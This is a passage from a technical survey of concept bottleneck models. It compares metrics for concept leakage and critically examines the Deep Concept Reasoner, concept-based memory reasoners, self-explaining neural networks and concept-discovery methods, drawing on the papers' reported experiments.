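Two older scores cover only leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept j from the model's output for concept i. The AUCs of these networks form a table, π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), contains the AUCs obtained from the true values of concept i. The oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two tables for k concepts:

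OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Squaring removes the sign, so the score rises whether an output carries too little information or too much.

The niche impurity score (NIS) is designed to detect information about a concept that is spread over several outputs. For each concept, it excludes the outputs whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well a network predicts the concept from the rest. It averages the resulting AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the remaining outputs don't help predict the concept.

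Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested OIS and NIS on two artificial sets of outputs for five concepts. In the pure set, each output was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept held and between 0 and 0.05 if it did not. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slots and used the slot to encode the other four concepts. From the pure set to the impure set, OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and NIS from 66.3% to 72.4%. Four existing metrics for how well a network separates independent factors barely changed.

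An OIS of 22.6% is still low for outputs that each contain all five concepts. If the small networks had recovered everything, the score would have been about 75%. Each slot was only about 0.003 wide, and the networks evidently missed most of the differences. Any score based on trained networks or classifiers has this weakness, since it reflects only the information they extract.

Parisini and colleagues also found that OIS was well above zero even for hard models, which by their definition cannot leak. OIS varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model, because the small networks train differently each time. They found that NIS was high for hard models too and tended to fall as leakage rose. Raman and colleagues found that neither score identified encoders that relied on the wrong part of the image, because neither measures which part a prediction comes from. Both scores are still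 used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*.

### Facts that no concept names

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces a score for what it calls nuisances, which are facts about the input that the concept list leaves out. For a nuisance n and the model's internal representation z, the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is

URR = I(n; z | c) / H(n)

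This is the share of the uncertainty about n that the representation removes beyond what the true concepts explain. The estimate again uses two classifiers, but they predict n instead of the answer. They need labels for n, which a real project would rarely have. On annotated datasets, researchers can hide some of the annotations from the model and keep them for the test.

In one experiment, models had to name the shape of an object in a simple coloured room. The colours of the floor and wall gave clues to the answer, but no concept covered them. The URR for these colours was 45.5% in an ordinary network and 18.1% in a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model also had a URR of 20.6% for the room's orientation, which had nothing to do with the answer. Scores that measure information about the answer would not count this information about orientation.

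On the bird data, the URR was below 5% for every model, including the ordinary network. These low values may be weak evidence about leakage, because the ratio divides by the total uncertainty about the nuisance and so stays small wherever the named concepts already predict most of the nuisance.

The same experiments are more favourable to OIS. Its rank correlation with URR was between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets, and the paper recommends it as a substitute when nuisance labels are missing. The models in this comparison differed greatly, and some had a penalty designed to remove nuisances, whereas Parisini and colleagues compared much more similar models. A noisy score could rank very different models correctly and still fail to separate similar ones.

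### Where the scores disagree

Three versions of the hidden-bit example show how much depends on the definition. The values below assume perfect estimation.

- **A:** The original example, with one concept whose output also reveals u.
- **B:** The same, except that u is now a second named concept with its own correct output. The label predictor still uses only the first output.
- **C:** Two concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. Each output also reveals one of two independent hidden bits, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of those bits is 1.

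| Case | Accuracy surplus | I(y; ĉ given c) | CTL | ICL | OIS | URR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 points | 0.5 bits | 0.62 | undefined | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.50 | undefined |
| C | 50 points | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In case B the true concepts determine the answer, so the accuracy surplus and the conditional measure are both zero. Yet correcting both concepts gives a wrong answer for a quarter of inputs, because the label predictor relies on the first output containing u. In case C the model gets every answer right from concepts that should be useless. CTL does not detect this because it is computed on one output at a time, and neither hidden bit alone carries any information about the answer.

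### How well the scores predict interventions

One way to judge a leakage score is to check whether it predicts what happens when someone corrects the concepts. Parisini and colleagues began with the task described earlier, in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts holds. They compared a hard model with soft models trained at λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. The hard model's accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more concepts. The soft models did worse, especially the one trained at λ = 0.01, which had weaker concept supervision.

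They then trained at least 60 models on each of eight datasets, varying λ and using either probabilities or logits. For each model, they measured the harm from leakage as the difference between the accuracy of a new label predictor trained on the true concepts and the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the same true concepts. The table shows the correlation of each score with this difference.

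| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic numbers, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Three-dimensional shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
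| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on every one, compared with three for OIS. OIS did slightly better than ICL on three of the shape datasets in Parisini and colleagues' results, although they state that both of their scores outperform OIS throughout. On the skin lesion dataset, CTL's correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in harm, which is a reason for caution about medical uses.

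### What makes the scores rise

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to establish the four causes of leakage mentioned earlier: weak concept supervision, overly expressive outputs, missing concepts, and a label predictor too simple for the task.

Stronger supervision helps only up to a point. At very high λ, training gave too little weight to the task. On one synthetic dataset, only three of five models exceeded 90% task accuracy at λ = 10, and on the three-dimensional shapes, leakage in soft models rose again. When supervision was weak, probabilities and logits leaked by similar amounts, so the form of the output mattered less.

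Reducing the bird concepts from 112 to 22, to study missing concepts, lowered the ceiling from 100% to 84%. Concepts were removed from the other datasets in the same way. At low λ, the soft models with missing concepts were about as accurate on the task as those with every concept, because leakage made up for the missing information. At high λ, their accuracy fell.

For the fourth cause, they changed the rule linking concepts to answers so that a linear label predictor could no longer represent it. On the synthetic numbers, the accuracy of a linear predictor trained on the true concepts fell from 100% to 69%. The change caused extra leakage, which high λ generally did not remove.

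Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor both lower accuracy and raise leakage, so the scores are not enough to determine which problem a model has. Parisini and colleagues recommend training increasingly flexible classifiers on the true concepts before building the model. If even the most flexible one performs poorly, the concept set is probably incomplete.

### Concept embedding models

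CTL is hard to apply to concept embeddings because the number of dimensions biases estimates of mutual information, and the true concept is a single number while its embedding is a vector. Parisini and colleagues therefore measured how much each vector reveals about the answer, without subtracting a baseline. Across their embedding models, this quantity rose and fell with task accuracy, but concept accuracy did not. They conclude that much of these models' accuracy comes from leakage.

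Each vector's information about other concepts increased with λ and with how often training included interventions, a different pattern from that in ordinary bottleneck models. The same settings also increased its information about its own concept. Over the same range, CTL and ICL computed from the concept probabilities fell. Someone who checked only the probabilities would conclude that leakage was disappearing, although it remained in the vectors that the label predictor uses.

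### When a near-zero score is misleading

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark with a known rule for sorting pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. One important feature is whether the feet are pointy or flat, but the models received a concept list that named only six of the ten foot shapes, because the other four never appeared in training.

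They computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model. They also ran a test that needs no true concept labels, replacing each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding adds no new information, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on something other than the rounded concept values.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded predictions |
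|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic, with a distribution over vectors for each concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based, with a score for how well image, concepts and label fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run. The last column averages ten runs and covers only the robots the researchers intervened on.

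The energy-based model has almost no leakage as measured by CTL and ICL. But Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image and uses its concepts only when someone intervenes. Its concept values therefore don't need to carry extra information. The coloured-room experiment measured the internal representation instead, and there an energy-based model had a URR of 47.1%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

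A low CTL or ICL therefore shows only that the estimator detected little surplus information in individual concept values or pairs of them. If the label predictor receives any input besides the concepts, a low score does not support the claim that the model reasons through its concepts. Even if the predictor receives only the concepts, the score does not rule out information that emerges only when several outputs are combined, as in case C.

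A higher CTL score does not prove that the model uses the surplus information. The plain bottleneck had 30 times the CTL of the energy-based model, yet rounding its concept predictions did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, so it never learned to use finer information.

The same issue arose with the embedding model. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could predict from their vectors whether the feet were pointy with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that the model's label predictor, which was also trained on familiar feet, could hardly use.

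The rounding test was most revealing when a language model had chosen the concepts and an automatic method had labelled them. Replacing a bottleneck model's predicted concepts with the true values reduced its accuracy by 7.8 points, and so did replacing them with its own rounded predictions. The harm therefore came from losing the exact predicted values, not from the corrections themselves. However, rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept, which a label predictor may legitimately use.

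## The Deep Concept Reasoner

Concept embeddings improve accuracy, but people can't interpret a vector such as (2.3, 0.3, −3.5). In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which aims to keep that accuracy while giving a readable explanation. For each input, neural networks use the embeddings to build a logical rule, such as "a banana is yellow and not round". The model then evaluates the rule on the concepts' truth degrees, numbers from 0 to 1 for how far each concept holds. Barbiero and colleagues call the model's decisions totally interpretable because this final calculation doesn't use the embeddings.

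### Writing and evaluating a rule

In ordinary logic a statement is either true (1) or false (0). Fuzzy logic also allows values in between, so it needs new definitions of "not", "and" and "or". "Not x" becomes 1 − x. For "and", product logic multiplies the two values, while Gödel logic takes the smaller one. For "or", Gödel logic takes the larger one. If "yellow" is 0.9 and "not round" is 0.8, then "yellow and not round" is 0.72 in product logic and 0.8 in Gödel logic. Ordinary gradient training works with either version, and Barbiero and colleagues used Gödel logic.

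Every rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. Each class has two small networks, φ and ψ, that build its rule. For each concept, φ determines whether the concept should be present or absent, and ψ whether it matters at all. Both networks take the concept's embedding and output a number from 0 to 1.

1. The role φ is near 1 if the concept should be present and near 0 if it should be absent. Combining it with the concept's truth degree c gives the truth degree of the condition, called a literal: ℓ = min{max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ)}. When φ = 1 this equals c, and when φ = 0 it equals 1 − c.
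2. The relevance ψ is near 1 if the concept matters. The model replaces the literal with max(1 − ψ, ℓ). When ψ = 0 this is 1, which cannot affect a minimum, so the concept drops out of the rule.
3. The output for the class is the smallest of the resulting values.

The following example has three concepts for the class "banana".

| Concept | Truth degree c | Role φ | Relevance ψ | Literal ℓ | After relevance |
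|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The output is 0.8, the smallest number in the last column. Rounding the roles and relevances gives the readable rule, "banana if and only if not round and yellow". The role of "soft" is undecided at 0.5, so its literal is 0.5 whatever its truth degree. This does not lower the output because "soft" has low relevance. If its relevance were 0.9, the output would fall to 0.5.

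### Keeping rules short

Short rules are easier to understand, so the relevance network makes the concepts compete. It first gives each of the k concepts a score and converts the scores to shares that add up to 1 (a softmax). With γ as the logarithm of a concept's share, the relevance is

ψ = σ(γ − τ × average of all γ)

At τ = 1, a concept is relevant if its score is above average. Scores of 0, 3 and 3 for "soft", "round" and "yellow" give relevances of 0.12, 0.73 and 0.73. Raising one score lowers the relevance of the other concepts. A user can increase τ to get longer rules or decrease it to get shorter ones.

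The published settings cast doubt on how much this mechanism affected the experiments. Barbiero and colleagues report τ = 100 for five of their six datasets, which had between 2 and 30 concepts. Each γ is negative, so subtracting 100 times their average adds a large positive number, and the formula gives every concept a relevance of almost exactly 1. The average rule lengths on three synthetic datasets fit this, since the rules used all the available concepts (two, three and two). But the averages of 1.0 concept on face photographs and 13.6 on molecules are lower than the formula implies, so the published description may be incomplete.

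### Global rules and counterfactuals

Each rule applies to a single input, and two inputs of the same class may get different rules. To summarise a class, Barbiero and colleagues round its rules from the training data to ordinary true-or-false logic and join them with "or". In a task where the model adds two handwritten digits, the summary for 17 is "(first is 9 and second is 8) or (first is 8 and second is 9)".

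Rules also help find counterfactuals, small changes that would alter the prediction. The procedure reverses the truth degree of the most relevant concept, then the next, until the prediction changes. In the banana example, changing "round" from 0.2 to 0.8 while keeping the rule fixed lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.2.

### Accuracy

Barbiero and colleagues tested the model on six datasets. Four had concept labels, which they used to train a concept embedding model that supplied the embeddings and truth degrees.

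| Dataset | Concepts | Answer | Concept labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Whether each of two numbers is above 0.5 | Whether exactly one of them is | Yes |
| Trigonometry | Whether each of three hidden numbers is positive | Whether the first two add up to more than zero | Yes |
| Dot | Whether each of two random arrows points the same way as a fixed arrow | Whether the two random arrows point the same way | Yes |
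| CelebA | Facial attributes | The class of a celebrity photograph | Yes |
| MNIST-Addition | The digits in two images | Their sum | No |
| Mutagenicity | Recurring parts of molecules | Whether the molecule causes mutations | No |

Barbiero and colleagues mainly compared the Deep Concept Reasoner with interpretable models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, that received only the truth degrees. Its AUC was up to about 25% higher, with the largest gains on Dot and CelebA, where they say the embeddings contain information that the truth degrees lack. The simpler models also improved in most cases when they received the embeddings, but their rules then referred to meaningless vector components. So the improvement came largely from the embeddings' extra information, the same information involved in concept leakage.

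The CelebA comparison put the simpler models at a particular disadvantage. Training used the three most common facial attributes, and testing used the third, fourth and fifth most common. A decision tree that had learned to use the first attribute therefore received a different attribute, or padding, in its place, and the interpretable models did little better than chance. The Deep Concept Reasoner did better because φ and ψ process each embedding separately and do not depend on a fixed list of concepts. This is an advantage when the concepts change, but the comparison is little evidence of how accurate the model is on a fixed set of concepts.

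Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) got less favourable results when they retrained the Deep Concept Reasoner for *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, using hard concepts for every model. On CelebA, where the task was now to get three attributes right at once, it scored 35.7%, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On ten bird species its AUC was 50%, which is chance. They were testing a rival to their own model, and used product logic and τ = 10 instead of the original settings, so the original version might have done better. Still, the results suggest the method is sensitive to how it is set up.

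### Learning digits and molecular parts without labels

MNIST-Addition consists of 30,000 pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum and not with the individual digits. The encoder has ten outputs for each image, so each pair has 20 concepts. There are 19 possible sums.

Barbiero and colleagues expected that, without a concept loss, the network could spread its ten outputs in any pattern and use the whole pattern as a code for the digit. To prevent this, they replaced the usual softmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which randomly picks one of the ten outputs according to their probabilities, to push the encoder towards a single output. They also added a second label predictor, a small network with 30 hidden units, that had to predict the sum from the concept probabilities alone, so that training would push the encoder to represent the digit in the concept probabilities and not just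 in the embeddings.

The model was 97.4% accurate. Four systems that were given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The global rules collected from 10,000 training examples covered all 100 combinations of digits correctly. The one incorrect rule, "3 and 6 make 8", came from a single example.

The experiment shows that the model can learn concepts and rules together from task labels. But the researchers still had to match each output to a digit afterwards, and this task is unusually helpful because its sums reveal which digit is which.

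The Mutagenicity dataset contains 4,337 molecules, and nobody had listed the concepts for it. Barbiero and colleagues first trained a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict whether each molecule causes mutations. Its four layers gave every atom a vector describing the atom and its surroundings up to four bonds away.

They then used k-means clustering to sort these vectors into 30 groups. This method starts with 30 centres, assigns each atom to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its atoms, and repeats. Each group became a concept, and a molecule's concept values recorded which groups its atoms belonged to. When a concept was present, they used the atom vector nearest the group's centre as its embedding.

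People had to work out what the groups meant by looking at examples. Some were easy to describe, such as one containing a particular structure of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the rules made sense because many included phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination. This is weak evidence, because toxic substances don't necessarily cause mutations, and rules with 13.6 concepts on average have many chances to include a harmful one. Decision trees that used the same concepts' truth degrees needed only 4.8. The groups also came from a network already trained on the answers, so they may reflect what helped that network predict the answers more than what a chemist would recognise.

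### What the tests of the rules measured

Barbiero and colleagues report error rates between 0.00% and 0.02% for the rules they list from XOR, Trigonometry and MNIST-Addition. The error rate is how often the rounded rule and the model's own fuzzy rule predict different answers. A low rate means that rounding rarely changed the prediction, so even a model with wrong rules could have a low rate.

The researchers separately compared the rules with known correct ones, and the rules they list match. But the Trigonometry comparison is odd, because the listed rule for "yes" is that all three hidden numbers are positive, although the answer depends only on the first two. When the first two have opposite signs, no rule about signs can determine the answer. The researchers attribute several mistakes on this dataset to wrongly predicted concepts, but in the cases they show, the first two predicted signs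 were opposite, so the rules would have been unreliable even with correct concepts.

They also measured how much explanations changed when they altered the input slightly without changing the prediction. On a scale where 0 means no change, the Deep Concept Reasoner scored 0.00 on three datasets and 0.17 on Dot. LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, scored between 0.01 and 1.90. Stable rules are useful, but they can still leave out the real reason for an answer.

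The counterfactual test measured how quickly each model lost confidence as its most relevant concepts were reversed, with lower scores being better. The Deep Concept Reasoner had the lowest average on Trigonometry and Dot. A decision tree was slightly better on XOR (0.339 against 0.344), although the paper reports XOR as a third win for the Deep Concept Reasoner. On Mutagenicity the tree was much better, at 0.185 against 0.705.

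### How the choice of rule can decide the answer

The case for interpretability is that the answer comes from a readable rule and readable concept values. However, the rule comes from the embeddings, and nothing limits what the embeddings contain. Suppose that only one concept is relevant (ψ = 1) and that its truth degree is 1. The formula then simplifies to

ŷ = min{max(1 − φ, 1), max(0, φ)} = φ

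If the truth degree is 1, the output equals the role φ, which a neural network computes from the embedding. If the truth degree is 0, the output is 1 − φ, which the embedding also controls. With the right rule, the model can therefore give either answer for any concept value.

In the earlier hidden-bit example, the only concept is c, an unnamed fact u is visible in the input, and the answer is "yes" only if c and u both equal 1. This time the truth degree is exactly c, but the embedding also contains u.

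| c | u | Truth degree | Role φ | Rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes if and only if c | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes if and only if not c | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes if and only if c | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes if and only if c | no |

All four answers are correct, although c alone allows at most 75% accuracy. The truth degrees carry no surplus information, so CTL computed from them would be zero. The model follows each rule exactly, but in the second row the explanation for "no" is that c holds, when the real reason is that u does not hold. An expert who checked c would find nothing to correct. Collecting the rules from inputs with the answer "yes" would give the global rule "yes if and only if c", which is wrong for the second row.

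The model can also mark every concept as irrelevant. The output is then 1, and the rule is simply "yes".

The XOR results imply that the embeddings carried information beyond their own concepts. The average rule length indicates that every rule used both concepts. If each embedding had carried information only about its own concept, each literal would have depended on that concept alone. To answer "yes" when only the second number is above 0.5, the first concept's literal must be true when the first number is low, and the second concept's literal must be true when the second number is high. To answer "yes" when only the first number is above 0.5, both literals must also be true in the opposite cases. Both literals would then always be true, and the model would answer "yes" for all inputs. Since the model learned the task, at least one embedding must have contained information about the other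 concept or about the answer.

The comparison by Debot and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They trained models on digit addition with digit labels, then repeated the experiment without the concepts for 0 and 1. The remaining concepts cannot distinguish a 0 from a 1. If all digits are equally common, 64% of pairs contain neither, and the best guess for the rest is right half the time, so the concepts alone allow at most 82% accuracy. Without the two concepts, an ordinary bottleneck model with a neural label predictor fell from 97.4% to 72.5%, while the Deep Concept Reasoner went from 90.7% to 92.2%. Its concept values were rounded and could not have supplied the missing information, so that information must have come through the choice of rule.

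*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats the generated rule as a side channel. In its example, five concepts are all true for some input. The model may choose the rule that all five must hold and correctly answer "yes", but a rule requiring only the first concept, or one that is always true, would give the same answer. The user can see which rule the model chose but not why.

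They also tested the model with a rule that could not depend on the input. On digit addition, the true concepts are enough to determine the sum, yet the Deep Concept Reasoner was accurate only when it could choose its rule based on the input. A single fixed conjunction cannot cover the different pairs of digits that make the same sum. The model may therefore need to vary its rule even when the concepts contain all the necessary information, because each rule is so limited.

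One can still defend the design as interpretable for a single prediction. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) propose that a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The user needs to understand only that knob. Similarly, someone who has the rule for a prediction can calculate its output for other concept values.

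But this forecast is reliable only if the rule stays the same. In a concept embedding model, correcting a concept also changes its vector, which can change the rule. Nor can a user predict which rule the next input will get. With the Deep Concept Reasoner, a user can see how the rule and the concepts produce the answer, but the choice of rule is as opaque as the output of any neural network.

### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

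Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their 2023 paper, writing that the model's global behaviour may not be directly interpretable and that the collected rules may not match its exact reasoning. They also warn that rules can become long when two classes differ only in a large number of concepts, though they consider this rare in practice. The model also needs concept embeddings as inputs, which requires either a dataset with concept labels or a good method for discovering concepts. The paper does not discuss whether the embeddings could decide the answer through the rule.

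*CLMN* (2025), which uses the same kind of role and relevance networks for text, argues that a classifier based on the rules alone will perform badly because it does not make full use of the text's feature vectors. Another part of its model therefore also contributes to the answer, so the rules are no longer the whole explanation.

### Choosing from a fixed set of rules

The concept-based memory reasoner of Debot and colleagues addresses the lack of global interpretability. Instead of writing a new rule for every input, it learns a small rulebook during training. Each rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. For each input, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to every rule, and the model adds up the results:

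P(yes) = Σ P(rule s is selected) × (value of rule s)

For example, a rulebook for bananas might contain "yellow and not round" for ripe ones and "not soft, not round and not yellow" for unripe ones. For a soft, yellow fruit that is not round, the first rule has the value 1 and the second 0. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9.

The selector could still get correct predictions from useless rules, so training also rewards rules that resemble the examples they are used for. When a rule is used for a positive example, the reward is greatest if the rule's roles match the example's concepts. If the rule is used for examples that differ on some concept, the reward favours making that concept irrelevant.

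The table compares this model with others from the same study, all using hard concepts. The second column is digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1. CEBaB is a set of restaurant reviews that the models classify as positive or negative, using concepts such as good food or bad service. The figures are accuracies, except those for the birds, which are AUCs.

| Model | Digit addition | Two digits missing | CelebA | Ten bird species | CEBaB |
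|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with neural label predictor | 97.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% | 55.8% | 83.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 92.4% | 92.9% | 65.4% | 57.0% | 83.3% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7% | 92.2% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 67.3% |
| Concept-based memory reasoner | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% | 60.1% | 85.1% |
| Network without concepts | 83.3% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 88.7% |

The memory reasoner did better than the Deep Concept Reasoner on every dataset shown. On the complete version of digit addition, it found all the correct rules in every run. In another test, the researchers made the rulebook too small for the model to do this, then added correct rules by hand during training. The model began using them, and its remaining rules also became correct.

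A fixed rulebook also lets users prove properties of the label predictor before using it. Debot and colleagues checked that their digit model never required one image to show two digits at once. On CelebA, they showed that a model with 12 concepts could never predict "wavy hair" for someone it had identified as bald. Such a proof covers only the step from concepts to label. If the encoder fails to recognise that a person is bald, the model may still predict wavy hair.

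Even with the rulebook, information can still leak through the choice of rule. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the selector to produce any answer. One rule is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. To answer "yes", the selector picks the first. To answer "no", it picks one of the other two that is false for the current input. They acknowledge that the choice of rule would then simply encode the answer. With two digits missing, the 94.7% accuracy is also above the 82% possible from the concepts alone, so the selector must have supplied information. Unlike with the Deep Concept Reasoner, though, a person can inspect the rulebook in advance and notice suspicious rules, such as one that is always true.

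Debot and Marra later removed the selector's influence by applying all the rules at once and answering "yes" if any of them held. With good enough rules, this should solve digit addition, but the memory reasoner could not do it accurately. This may be partly because they had switched off the reward for rules that resemble their inputs. When they took most of the rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, the model became almost perfectly accurate and its answers hardly depended on the selector. For this task at least, the difficulty was in learning the rules, which the decision tree, a more traditional method, did better.

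Other work varies what the model can choose from. In *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, Debot and Marra combine a predictor that can be interpreted for each input with one that can be interpreted as a whole. In preliminary tests, the two parts learned to agree, and accuracy was comparable to that of other models. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) replace the logical rules with a finite set of formulas. These can be linear, or the model can discover them using mathematical operations that the user allows. They found that changing the number and type of formulas lets users trade accuracy against interpretability.

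*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical version of the memory reasoner that also uses rules to predict concepts. The encoder predicts only a few starting concepts directly from the input. The model derives the others from these by rules, for instance inferring "danger in front" from "pedestrian present". It learns an order for the concepts and allows rules to use only earlier ones, which prevents circular definitions. It rounds each concept's value to 0 or 1 before using it in a rule, to avoid leakage through soft values.

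Its concept accuracy was similar to that of other models on four image datasets. Its main advantage was in interventions, because correcting one concept can also correct those derived from it. Corrections helped far more than in models that predict every concept separately, and at least as much as in two other models that link their concepts. Rules supplied by people also reduced the need for concept labels. On digit addition, these rules defined 18 concepts in terms of the other ten, and the model stayed accurate with only a small share of the labels.

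The hierarchical model still uses an embedding of the input to help select its rules, and it can represent any yes-or-no classification with two rules per concept. Information that the concepts don't represent can therefore affect which rules the model selects at every level, including the rules that produce the concepts.

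## Finding concepts from inputs and task labels alone

The Deep Concept Reasoner learned digits without digit labels, but only because the sums in its task reveal which digit is which. Most tasks need another substitute for the missing labels. A method can require the concepts to contain enough information to rebuild the input or predict the answer. It can also allow only a few concepts to be active at once, make them differ between classes, or tie each one to a prototype, a learned typical example. Several of these methods start from a pretrained image network, which supplies unnamed features.

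A discovered concept can be useful because it helps predict the answer, matches a concept people already have, or makes sense to a user. Being useful in one of these ways does not guarantee being useful in the others. For example, anyone can recognise a bird's feet, but having feet does not distinguish one species from another.

### Self-explaining neural networks

A linear model is easy to explain because it multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but replaced the features with learned concepts and let the weights depend on the input:

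score = θ₁(x) ĉ₁(x) + … + θ_k(x) ĉ_k(x)

One network computes the concept values ĉ and a larger one computes the weights θ. A concept with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 adds 1.8 to the score, and one with a value of 0.2 and a weight of −1 subtracts 0.2. The explanation lists each concept with its weight.

Weights that can change freely would make the model as opaque as any other neural network, so training adds a stability penalty. When a pixel changes, the score can change because the concept values change or because the weights do. The penalty measures only the second effect:

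L_θ = ‖∇score − Σ θᵢ ∇ĉᵢ‖ = ‖Σ ĉᵢ ∇θᵢ‖

Here ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each pixel. The penalty is zero if the weights stay constant for small changes to the image. It does not compare very different images, so two of them with the same concept values can still get different weights. Information outside the concepts can therefore affect the answer through the weights, much as it does through the choice of rule in the Deep Concept Reasoner.

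To learn concepts without labels, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a decoder that reconstructs the image from the concept values, and encourage each image to activate only a few concepts. The full loss is L_Y + a L_θ + b L_R, where L_R is the reconstruction error and a and b are chosen weights. People then interpret each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most.

On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the penalty at its strongest setting. One of the concepts seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model was 78.6% accurate, but its concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes, which few people would have chosen to describe animals and vehicles. It classified one deer as a ship, apparently because the background was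 blue.

### Requiring the concepts to be sufficient

Yeh and colleagues look for concepts inside a network that is already trained. Each concept is a direction in the activations of one layer. For every part of the input, such as an image patch, the method measures how closely the activations point in that direction and sets low values to zero. A small network, g, then tries to reconstruct the layer's activations from these concept scores, and the original network's remaining layers make the prediction. The completeness score is

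η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable through the concept scores, A_model is the original network's accuracy and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that was 90% accurate. If guessing is right half the time, the concept scores alone gave about 89%.

The concepts must be judged as a set. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two independent facts holds, and each fact is true half the time. Either fact alone gives a completeness of 0, and both together give 1. To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is the average rise in completeness when that concept is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. In this example, each fact gets 0.5.

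Training adjusts the concept directions and g to maximise the probability of the correct label. It also rewards each direction for being close to its nearest patches and penalises directions for resembling each other. The reward and penalty are meant to make the concepts coherent, since completeness alone does not.

A high completeness score can overstate how much a short list of concepts explains. Each concept has a real-valued score for each part of the input, so a review with 50 parts and four concepts has 200 such values. Earlier experiments with random concepts showed that these values can carry a lot of information. Yeh and colleagues note that if a set of concepts is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

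One test of the method used images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five affected the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the most common shape. The students identified all five relevant shapes using this method, compared with an average of 3.9 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and 3.8 using k-means clustering. This is good evidence that the method can recover known concepts, but the shapes were distinct and occurred independently, which is rarely true of concepts in photographs.

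Reconstruction and completeness are related. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

incompleteness ≤ prediction error after reconstruction ≤ L × reconstruction error

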